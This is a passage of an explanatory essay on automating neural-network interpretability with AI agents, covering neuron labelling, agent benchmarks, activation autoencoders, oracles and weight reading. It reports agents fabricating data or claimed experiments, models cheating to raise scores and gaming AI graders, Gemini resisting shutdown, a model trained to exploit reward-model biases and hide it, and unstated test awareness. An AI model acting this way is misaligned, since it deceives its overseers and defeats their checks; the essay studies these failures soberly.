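*Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of cases, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. Some pushes left the model incoherent, so the project tried again with weaker ones and collected 1,891,603 replies in all. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person almost three working years.

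Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels. The makers reran 580 clear cases under slightly different computing conditions, and 536 came out the same. This tested how stable the replies were, so it doesn't show whether the labels are right. The project also used only one question, and the neuron associated with the smallpox virus may do something quite different when the model is writing a recipe.

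None of these agents had to be superhuman, and human researchers can use them too. A superhuman AI would have an overwhelming advantage over people who label by hand. To outdo people who direct thousands of ordinary agents, it would have to write better descriptions or do better at the work that comes after labelling.

### What remains slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, then

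speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose explaining a network takes 1,000 hours, 900 of which are spent describing neurons. If agents describe neurons 1,000 times faster, those 900 hours shrink to 54 minutes, but the other 100 hours remain. The whole job then takes 100.9 hours, which is only about 10 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would save only another 54 minutes.

| Share of the work that becomes 1,000 times faster | Speedup of the whole |
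|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

Checking results is one part of the work that is still slow. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of several months' work with research agents, calls human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments. The company's researchers cannot skip it because their agents tended to be too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug stopped them from producing real results, and some mistook a perfect score caused by a coding error for a breakthrough.

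Several agents can work on the same question, and it helps when they reach the same conclusion independently, but someone still has to judge the result. Researchers can still go on to related questions before the result is checked.

A superhuman AI might do its own checking, which would speed up this part too. If the other 100 hours in the example became 20 times faster, the whole job would be about 170 times faster. Amdahl's law therefore limits an AI only where it cannot make some step much faster. If people want to verify the result themselves before they rely on it, their reading time is one such step. A chain of experiments is another, at least in part, because an interpreter who needs one result to design the next experiment cannot run both at once, however many agents are available.

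The hardest step may be combining the labels into an explanation of the whole network. In the ten-weight network, the labels "positive" for neuron A and "negative" for neuron B are correct after the first number and would pass every test described above, but neither includes the fact that the two neurons together store that number.

Trying every combination would take too long to replace such ideas. The neurons of Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs. If 5,000 agents each examined one pair per second, they would need about seven months. Examining every group of three at the same rate would take about 91,000 years, and many circuits have far more than three parts.

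A sensible interpreter would use gradients to find which neurons affect one another on a given input, and would ignore most combinations because most neurons are only weakly active. That can still leave many neurons to describe for a single word, and inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per word to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9 percent.

Good labels do help an interpreter join the pieces. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which confirms that models spread facts widely. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so an interpreter with reliable descriptions could recognise the pieces of a fact even when they lie in different layers.

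An AI may also be better suited to this step than people. At 20 words per neuron, the descriptions for Qwen3-8B would total almost 9 million words, or about 90 long books. A person could read them all in four months of full-time work but could not keep them all in mind. If an AI could search them in seconds and notice that a neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 30 belong to the same computation, it would have an advantage that people could not easily match by working more hours.

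How useful that advantage is depends on whether joining the parts mainly requires searching or finding the right concepts. Atkinson and Feucht concluded from the early work on automated description that "the hard parts of interpretability are primarily conceptual", since nobody knew which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. The work on Qwen has made neurons a more plausible choice of unit, but what form an interpretation should take is still an open question.

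ARC's 432-weight network supports their view, because one person could describe all its neurons in a day and still not have the explanation ARC wants. If describing neurons is even 10 percent of the work on such a network, doing it 1,000 times faster makes the whole job only 1.1 times faster.

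## Running experiments on networks and judging the results

To get from labels to an explanation, an interpreter has to guess how the parts of a network work together and then test the guess. An *interpretability agent* is an AI system that does this by itself, choosing experiments on a target network, running them and interpreting the results. Most are language models that can write code and use standard interpretability tools.

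In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power. An agent with access to a network's internals can repeat a run exactly, changing only a single neuron, so any difference in the result must come from that change. Networks are also easy to copy, so a thousand agents can each work on their own copy and replace it if they ruin it.

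An interpreter can even retrain the network with one thing changed, such as a topic left out of the training text, whereas a psychologist can't raise the same child twice under different conditions. Retraining is expensive, though, and its cost rises steeply with the size of the network, so researchers mostly do it with small models.

Like Goodfire, Tan sees reviewing the agents' work as the bottleneck. Tan's group found agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. Another agent "validated" a part of a circuit by checking that it appeared in the list of parts the agent had started with.

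### One agent's loop

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. One of its tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". The agent is given 20 such sentences and a list of the network parts that earlier researchers found to matter, and has to work out what each part does.

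Most of these parts are *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The agent can see which words a head takes information from and which next words its output makes more likely. It can also use *activation patching*, which means replacing a part's activation on one sentence with its activation on another.

In each round the agent reads the latest results, writes down a few hypotheses that would explain them, and picks experiments to tell the hypotheses apart. Suppose it notices a head that looks back at "Mary" from the end of the sentence. The investigation might go like this:

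1. *Hypotheses.* The head may pick out the name that appears only once, or it may pick out the first name in the sentence. The original sentence fits both.
2. *Experiment.* The agent tries "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the head still looks at "Mary", the second hypothesis is wrong.
3. *Intervention.* The agent runs the original sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", records the head's output, and patches it into the original run. If "Anna" becomes more likely as the next word, the head is carrying the name itself. If nothing changes, the head may be looking at "Mary" without affecting the answer.
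4. *Revised hypothesis.* The agent now believes that the head copies the name that appears once. It tries "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", to see whether the head works only in sentences about giving.

The sentence about Sarah comes from one of the agent's runs. So does a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client, which the agent used to test whether a head worked only on people. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool uses for each part it analysed. It used its tools 6,382 times in all, which would take a person more than half a working year at ten minutes per use. Agents may also get richer tools, such as natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (networks trained to answer questions about activations).

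### Finding one feature among 131,072

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a narrower job with a measurable result. The target network was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion weights, and a sparse autoencoder had already broken its activations into 131,072 features. An agent received a concept, such as cats or the Portuguese language, and had to find the one feature that best represented it. It could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features fired on them, or measure how strongly candidate features of its choice fired.

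Tan and colleagues used 20 concepts and had each agent repeat every search three times. For comparison they used features that experts had picked from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. Each submitted feature received three scores:

- *Rank* compares how prominently the feature fires on relevant texts, among all 131,072 features, with how prominently the experts' feature fires. Equal prominence scores 100.
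- *Activation* measures how well the feature separates relevant texts from others. If a relevant text excites the feature more than an irrelevant one 96 percent of the time, the score is 100 × (2 × 0.96 − 1), or 92.
- *Steering* measures what happens when the evaluator pushes the network's activations in the feature's direction. A judge model rates from 0 to 4 how far the replies express the concept. If the average is 0.2 without the push or with a random one, and 1.4 with it, the score is 100 × (1.4 − 0.2)/4, or 30.

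| | Experts' features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were often good at designing experiments. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that fired at about 33 on sentences about cats. Opus 5 then tested it on phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. The candidate fired at 44 on "Copycat killer" and at about 25 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that it was detecting the letters, rejected it, and then found the experts' feature.

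The same model, Opus 5, failed to find a feature for Portuguese. It ran a sensible test, writing a sentence in Portuguese and translating it into Spanish and English. The feature it chose fired more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway, and it scored 13.9 overall. Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and tested its candidate on a medical history that contained no symptoms. The candidate fired at about 70, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report.

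More searching did not reliably help, and taking more measurements will not help an interpreter much if it misreads them. Opus 5 tested about 80 candidates per concept, while Kimi K3 tested 32, using half as many texts, and did slightly better.

However, the experts' lead is partly an artefact of the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature did (88.8 against 85). But the feature fired weakly, so its Rank score was about 4, which pulled its average down to 64. Someone who wanted to make the model produce Portuguese might well prefer Sol's feature.

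The steering comparison was also uneven. The agents could measure activations during the search but could not try steering before choosing features. Some of the experts' features, including the one for cats, came from a public list of features already set up for steering. The agents may therefore have fallen short more because they couldn't test steering than because they lacked ability.

### Redoing six published analyses

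Explaining a whole circuit is harder. Haklay and colleagues had their agent redo six analyses published by human researchers, covering circuits with 8 to 64 parts. These circuits performed tasks such as forming acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5 then judged whether each of the agent's explanations matched one of the published ones.

The agent did fairly well, though it seldom matched the experts completely. But a much simpler system also did fairly well. In that system, Claude received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanations in one go, without running its own experiments. Either the agent's experiments added little, or agreement with experts is a poor measure of what they added. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that measure.

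One problem is that the experts can be wrong. Earlier researchers had described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended mainly to the previous word in only 42 percent of them, so an agent that reported this correctly would lose marks.

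Another problem is that Claude may have relied on memory. When asked what it knew about the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, it listed the heads by number and described their jobs. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the published terms, so nobody reading its explanations would have noticed that it already knew the circuit.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results by mixing them with shuffled ones:

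result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once the corruption level α passed 0.7, so it was using the results and not only reciting from memory. Below that level accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that Claude was filling the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still visible.

A judge can also do well by guessing, because there are few published explanations to choose from. One of the six circuits has only two groups of parts, so a judge that matched explanations at random would be right half the time.

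These problems would get worse with a superhuman interpreter. Scoring it by its agreement with experts would give it no credit for finding what they missed and would penalize it whenever it corrected them.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the network predicts. The size of the change can serve as a distance between the heads, and a good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

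(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6. Across the five circuits tested, average scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's, and from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts'. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the right answer, and the experts still scored higher on average, though the agent's best run beat them on some tasks.

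The swap test checks only the grouping, though, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Even the experts' scores are low, perhaps because two heads can do the same job but require input in different forms, just as a Greek-to-English translator may be unable to replace a Korean-to-English one.

### Looking for something new

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system to find mechanisms that nobody had published. One agent proposes hypotheses, one runs experiments, one verifies the results and one decides what to revise. The hypothesis agent draws on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work, and the experiment agent on a library of 32 methods. The verification agent checks that every reported result comes from a completed experiment, which addresses the failure that Chenhao Tan's group saw. It also repeats successful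 experiments with other methods, data or models. People choose the topic and can intervene later.

The first of four case studies is about *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they never mention it. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about laboratories, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a "student" model on those. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of test questions, up from 20.3 percent before training.

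Training on any laboratory advice might have had this effect, so Mechanist also trained a student on safe answers from an ordinary teacher. That student gave unsafe answers only 18.3 percent of the time. The two students differed only in their teachers, which suggests that the unsafe teacher caused the effect.

The filter could still have let through some subtly bad advice. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection, because a banana is easier to recognise than bad advice. A teacher that preferred bananas produced pictures of fruit, and a filter removed every picture with a banana in it. The student still drew a banana as its favourite fruit 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for a student of an ordinary teacher.

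The second case study is closer to explaining a circuit. Suppose a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and a text mentions that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model should give different answers when someone asks where the final is and where James thinks it is. Mechanist looked for the heads responsible in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, and switched them off:

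| Heads switched off | Correct about the fact | Correct about James's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| One head in layer 4 | 71% | 34% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 21% | 100% |

Switching off the head in layer 4 hardly affected the model's predictions on ordinary text, so the damage was specific. Wang and colleagues conclude that separate heads handle the two kinds of question.

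I think the last row also fits a simpler explanation. A model that always repeated James's belief, whatever the question, would score 100 percent on his belief and close to zero on the fact. The three heads may therefore hold back a tendency to repeat what the text has just mentioned, in which case they might have little to do with beliefs. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

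In the third case study, Mechanist strengthened the heads suited to each question, which made the model's answers more accurate. This is good evidence that those heads matter, but strengthening them would improve the answers under either description of what they do. In the fourth case study, Mechanist steered features inside models of biology towards desired outcomes. Wang and colleagues also had the system reproduce 16 published papers, which it did more reliably than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

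### Judging which research is worth doing

A researcher first has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, which experienced researchers scored, discussed in pairs and scored again. Models then had to pick the better proposal from each of 92 pairs.

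The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, or on about 55 of 92 pairs. Tossing a coin would give 46, plus or minus about 5. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

The human figure is inflated because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before the discussion and filtering, agreement was 53 percent. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This test also measures agreement, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

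Studies of other fields also find that models have weak judgment, but at different stages of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people pursued. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals with no human counterpart, so these were probably not brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

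A study from August 2026 gives a much more favourable picture of AI researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried them, saw the scores and tried again. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

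share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 percent honest answers to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over several tests, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

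For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

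Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not see their scores and revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score was off by about 3 points at random, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Luck doesn't explain the whole result, since the winning methods also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. But the study compares a single informed guess with a long search, so it provides little evidence about whether people or agents guess better.

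In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, rating one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

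The agents had started in directions much like the authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. The agents also left more than half of their main budget unspent. The authors knew they were reviewing AI work, which may have made them harsher, but the AI reviewers had already raised many of the same complaints.

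Agents have done best where they could check each attempt against a score. This was also true within the search for features, where the agents came within 6 percent of the experts on activation, which they could measure as they worked, but reached only a little over half the experts' result on steering, which they couldn't measure.

However, a number can correct a mistake only after somebody has decided what counts as success, and in research that decision is often most of the work. Opus 5 had both of the numbers it needed to reject its Portuguese feature. If someone had told it to maximise the Portuguese activation minus the English one, the feature would have scored −0.69 and Opus 5 would surely have dropped it.

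### Whether understanding has a score

Some kinds of understanding are easy to score. An interpreter can use a neuron's label to predict when the neuron will fire, or an explanation of a circuit to predict what will happen if part of it is switched off. Running the network then shows whether the prediction is right, however capable the interpreter is. An agent could set some experiments aside, write its explanation, and count how many of their results the explanation predicts.

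Such a score covers only the experiments someone thought to include. An explanation of Pythia-1B's belief heads might correctly predict the answers to a thousand questions about football but fail on a question about religion. Two explanations can also predict the same results, as with James and the World Cup, and thinking of an experiment that distinguishes them takes the same judgment that the score was meant to replace.

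ARC's standard is an exception, because anyone can compare an explanation's estimate of the network's average error with the real error. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists challenges like ARC's among the tasks that people can safely hand to AI, since even an untrustworthy agent can't dispute the result. The most demanding kind of understanding may therefore suit AI better than the looser kinds do. Mathematics is an encouraging precedent, since others can check its results too, and Hall and Myers note that AI has been solving extremely hard open problems in mathematics at a remarkable pace. But an average can still hide rare cases, such as the ties on which the ten-weight network gives no answer.

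Researchers can also plant a right answer in a network. They can build the network from a known program, as with the ten weights, so that an explanation is correct if it recovers the program. Or they can run an *auditing game*, which frmsaul also lists, where one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team has to find it. A planted answer avoids the problem that Haklay and colleagues found with published ones, because the organisers know it is right and no agent can have read it beforehand.

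Success at finding planted answers may not carry over to natural ones. A planted aim is usually a single thing that can be stated in a sentence, and the team looking for it knows that it exists. It may also be easier to see. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject leaves clearly readable traces in its activations. An aim that emerged gradually over all of training might leave no such trace, and might not fit in a sentence. An agent's failure in auditing games would therefore be more informative than its success, because an agent that can't find a planted aim shouldn't be relied on to find one that arose by accident.

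Researchers can sometimes check explanations of natural behaviour too. Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that Gemini resisted shutdown because it was confused about whether shutdown took priority. When they changed the instruction, the resistance stopped. If an interpreter attributes a behaviour to certain training texts, someone can retrain the model without them and see whether the behaviour disappears. These checks work for behaviour that people have already noticed, but they do little to test a report that a model has no dangerous aims, because there is no observed behaviour to remove.

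A badly designed score can be worse than no score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects by AI agents at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Its case studies include scores that didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve, and models that blatantly cheated to raise their scores. Each project also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

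Using more agents to check the work helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a checker misses a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time. Three independent checkers would all miss it once in 1,000 cases, but three copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it once in 10. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI research could therefore convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Human researchers also share biases, as the forum version of the argument acknowledges, but they are not copies of one another.

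### Whether judgment improves with capability

These results come from agents of 2025 and 2026, and some evidence suggests that a superhuman AI might judge research far better. Agents that ranked higher on a general measure of AI capability also tended to be better at finding features, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two rankings. According to analyses cited by Hall and Myers, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and is now above a human expert baseline. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could match people on their test, and Fable 5 already scored 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions.

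However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the same test, despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test's 92 pairs are too few to rank models with any confidence. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very intelligent but very unwise, and good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. That is one commentator's impression, but both it and the test scores are what one would expect if training improves only the abilities that can be scored.

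People develop research judgment slowly, by working on perhaps a few dozen projects and seeing which ones succeed. An AI studying small networks could finish thousands of projects in a year and check its early hunches against the results. Few subjects offer such quick feedback, so an AI might learn good judgment more easily in interpretability than in medicine or politics. Because it would learn mainly from claims that experiments can settle within days, it would improve least at judging whether an explanation will hold in situations no one has yet produced.

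## Giving activations and weights directly to another network

The agents described so far study a network much as people do, by designing experiments and reading the results. Unlike people, a language model can also take another network's activations as part of its input, and it can be trained to describe in words what they contain.

### From an activation to a paragraph

The activations that one layer passes on for one word form a list of numbers called a *vector*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built their natural language autoencoder to describe such vectors in words. It consists of two networks that both start as copies of the target network. The *verbalizer* receives a vector and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a vector from it. If this vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information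 in the original.

A language model first turns every word of its prompt into a vector, so it is easy to insert a vector from elsewhere. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to explain a vector and a placeholder for it. Software replaces the placeholder's vector with a rescaled one from the target network, and the verbalizer then writes its answer as usual.

The *reconstruction loss* measures how far the recovered vector ĥ is from the original vector h:

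loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each number in h and its counterpart in ĥ. If vectors had only two numbers and the reconstructor turned (0.8, 0.6) into (0.6, 0.8), the loss would be 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. If always guessing the average vector gave a loss of 0.4, the reconstruction would explain 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 80 percent, of the variation between vectors.

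Training has two stages:

1. *Imitation.* At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never met a vector from a middle layer where a word should be. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads passages that break off midway and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to get from the target's vector to the summary, and the reconstructor learns to get from the summary to the vector. After this stage, the pair explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation.
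2. *Reinforcement learning.* The verbalizer now writes its own descriptions and earns a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction loss, so descriptions that help the reconstructor become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. By the end, the pair explains 60 to 80 percent.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. The two networks could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the first stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's language close to where it started. They also tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' meaning.

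### What the descriptions found, and what they invented

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Asking specific questions would probably not have led to this discovery, since nobody had a reason to ask about the user's nationality.

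The descriptions also revealed suspicions that Opus 4.6 had not written down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of its responses and checked whether the description for any of them mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, at least one description did so in more than 5 percent of responses, and on seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the questions more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions tracked a real suspicion. The rate does not measure how strong that suspicion was.

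A harder trial was an auditing game in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of another model's odd behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had trained that model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training. The study supposedly listed 52 biases in these graders, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

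Agents using a natural language autoencoder could find the answer without seeing any of Haiku's training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, and the natural language autoencoder described this as a known bias of reward models. But agents that could search only the text from Haiku's first stage of training found the made-up study almost immediately, and adding the natural language autoencoder didn't help them. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

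This success is slightly ambiguous because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It may have filled in details from its own training that the vector only partly encoded. Its output still helps an auditor find out what Haiku has learned, but it is weaker evidence that Haiku was using the idea at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward models behind them.

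The verbalizer's main known fault is that it invents details. Given a vector from a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Such false claims are common, and further training did not make them rarer. Its claims are more often right about a text's general theme than about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring words is more likely to be true.

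The reconstructor is only a weak check on such errors. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is unreliable in any single case. A false claim can even help, because the name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, which is most of the information needed for the reconstruction.

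The descriptions also cover only what a vector contains at one point, not how earlier layers produced it or how later layers will use it. In the ten-weight network, a perfect verbalizer might output "the first number was 5" after the first step, but an interpreter would still have to work out how the network compares that number with the second. Natural language autoencoders therefore help most with labelling, and help identify causes mainly by suggesting what to test.

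They also take a lot of computation to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 words and word fragments for each vector, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every word of a transcript longer than about 10,000 words.

### Asking a question instead

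An activation oracle receives activations and a question, such as whether the model believes it is being tested, and answers in words. Its developers train it mainly on questions whose answers they already know, whereas a natural language autoencoder needs no known answers because its output can be checked against the original vector. The oracle's advantage is that an interpreter can ask exactly what they want to know.

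The oracle can also guess from the question. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle might give a plausible "yes" without using the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave the irrelevant explanation that a certain name was meant to be memorable.

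According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), earlier researchers warned that an oracle may be right only because it reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that, in which case an interpreter could simply have read the text. They also found half of the oracles' free-form answers too generic to check. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests that auditors first check the answers an oracle gives most confidently. If one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence about two-thirds of the time or more, but high confidence is far from a guarantee that an answer is right.

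In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how the oracle receives them. These changes made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

An interpretability agent may gain little from such a tool. *Activation Oracles* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, cautions that simpler approaches may do as well on some common tasks. An agent may also be unable to ask the oracle its own questions, which removes the tool's main attraction. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for agents to uncover, the agent received only the answers to one standard question, asked five times for every word of 50 fixed prompts, and had to find the useful answers itself.

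### Reading weights as text

Weights, unlike activations, don't depend on the input, so an interpreter that could read them directly might learn about behaviour that no test has triggered. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks directly. Given one network's 17,253 weights as plain text, it identified the game the network played as Breakout, with 99 percent confidence.

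The post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describes several experiments under very different conditions, which Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, set out side by side. The main ones that involved trained networks were these:

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 right |
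| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that drives a car in a game | 172,000 | The weights as text and a record of one failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million each | Programs that analyse the weights | Failed |
| The same, with more access | 270 million each | Programs, plus attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
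| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Programs, plus 50 runs on batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

Astra read the weights without tools only in the first three tasks. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that MIT's team released complete logs, and that an audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns confirmed it had no tools beyond those allowed. But three correct choices, each between two models, would happen by luck one time in eight.

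The games were also unusually easy to recognise. Each network received a 10 by 10 grid through five labelled channels, such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each cell in each channel had 32 weights leading to the first layer, which made up 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) squared each cell's 32 weights, added them and took the square root. Two weights of 3 and 4 would give 5, while 0.3 and 0.4 would give 0.5, so the results show which cells the network gives the most weight to.

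The strong squares for the Breakout agent, when plotted, form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The calculation takes three lines of code, and a person with a computer could make the pictures in a minute. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from them, though one commenter on the essay disagreed that the pictures are so obvious.

What Astra did without a computer is still remarkable, but it may not show a special talent for networks. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave it the colour values of an image as a long line of numbers, without telling it the image's width or that it showed a playing card. Astra correctly guessed the jack of spades. It may have recognised the Breakout network in much the same way, as a picture in a list of numbers. Recognising the games also doesn't require the strongest model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen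 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to an open model on a laptop. The model named three of the games, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

Reading the middle of a language model this way would be much harder, because there are no labels for what each number in a middle layer refers to. Astra did find every attention head that copies earlier text in three small language models of 7.2 million weights each, with no false positives. But it did this by writing programs, using a method that human researchers had published.

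Large networks also have too many weights to fit in a prompt. If the estimate of 1.75 trillion weights is right, GPT-4 is roughly 100 million times as large as the Breakout network. At five word fragments per weight, its weights would fill nearly nine million prompts of a million fragments each. An AI would have to analyse such a model as people do, with programs that select and summarise the weights.

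### Changing 0.016 percent of a language model

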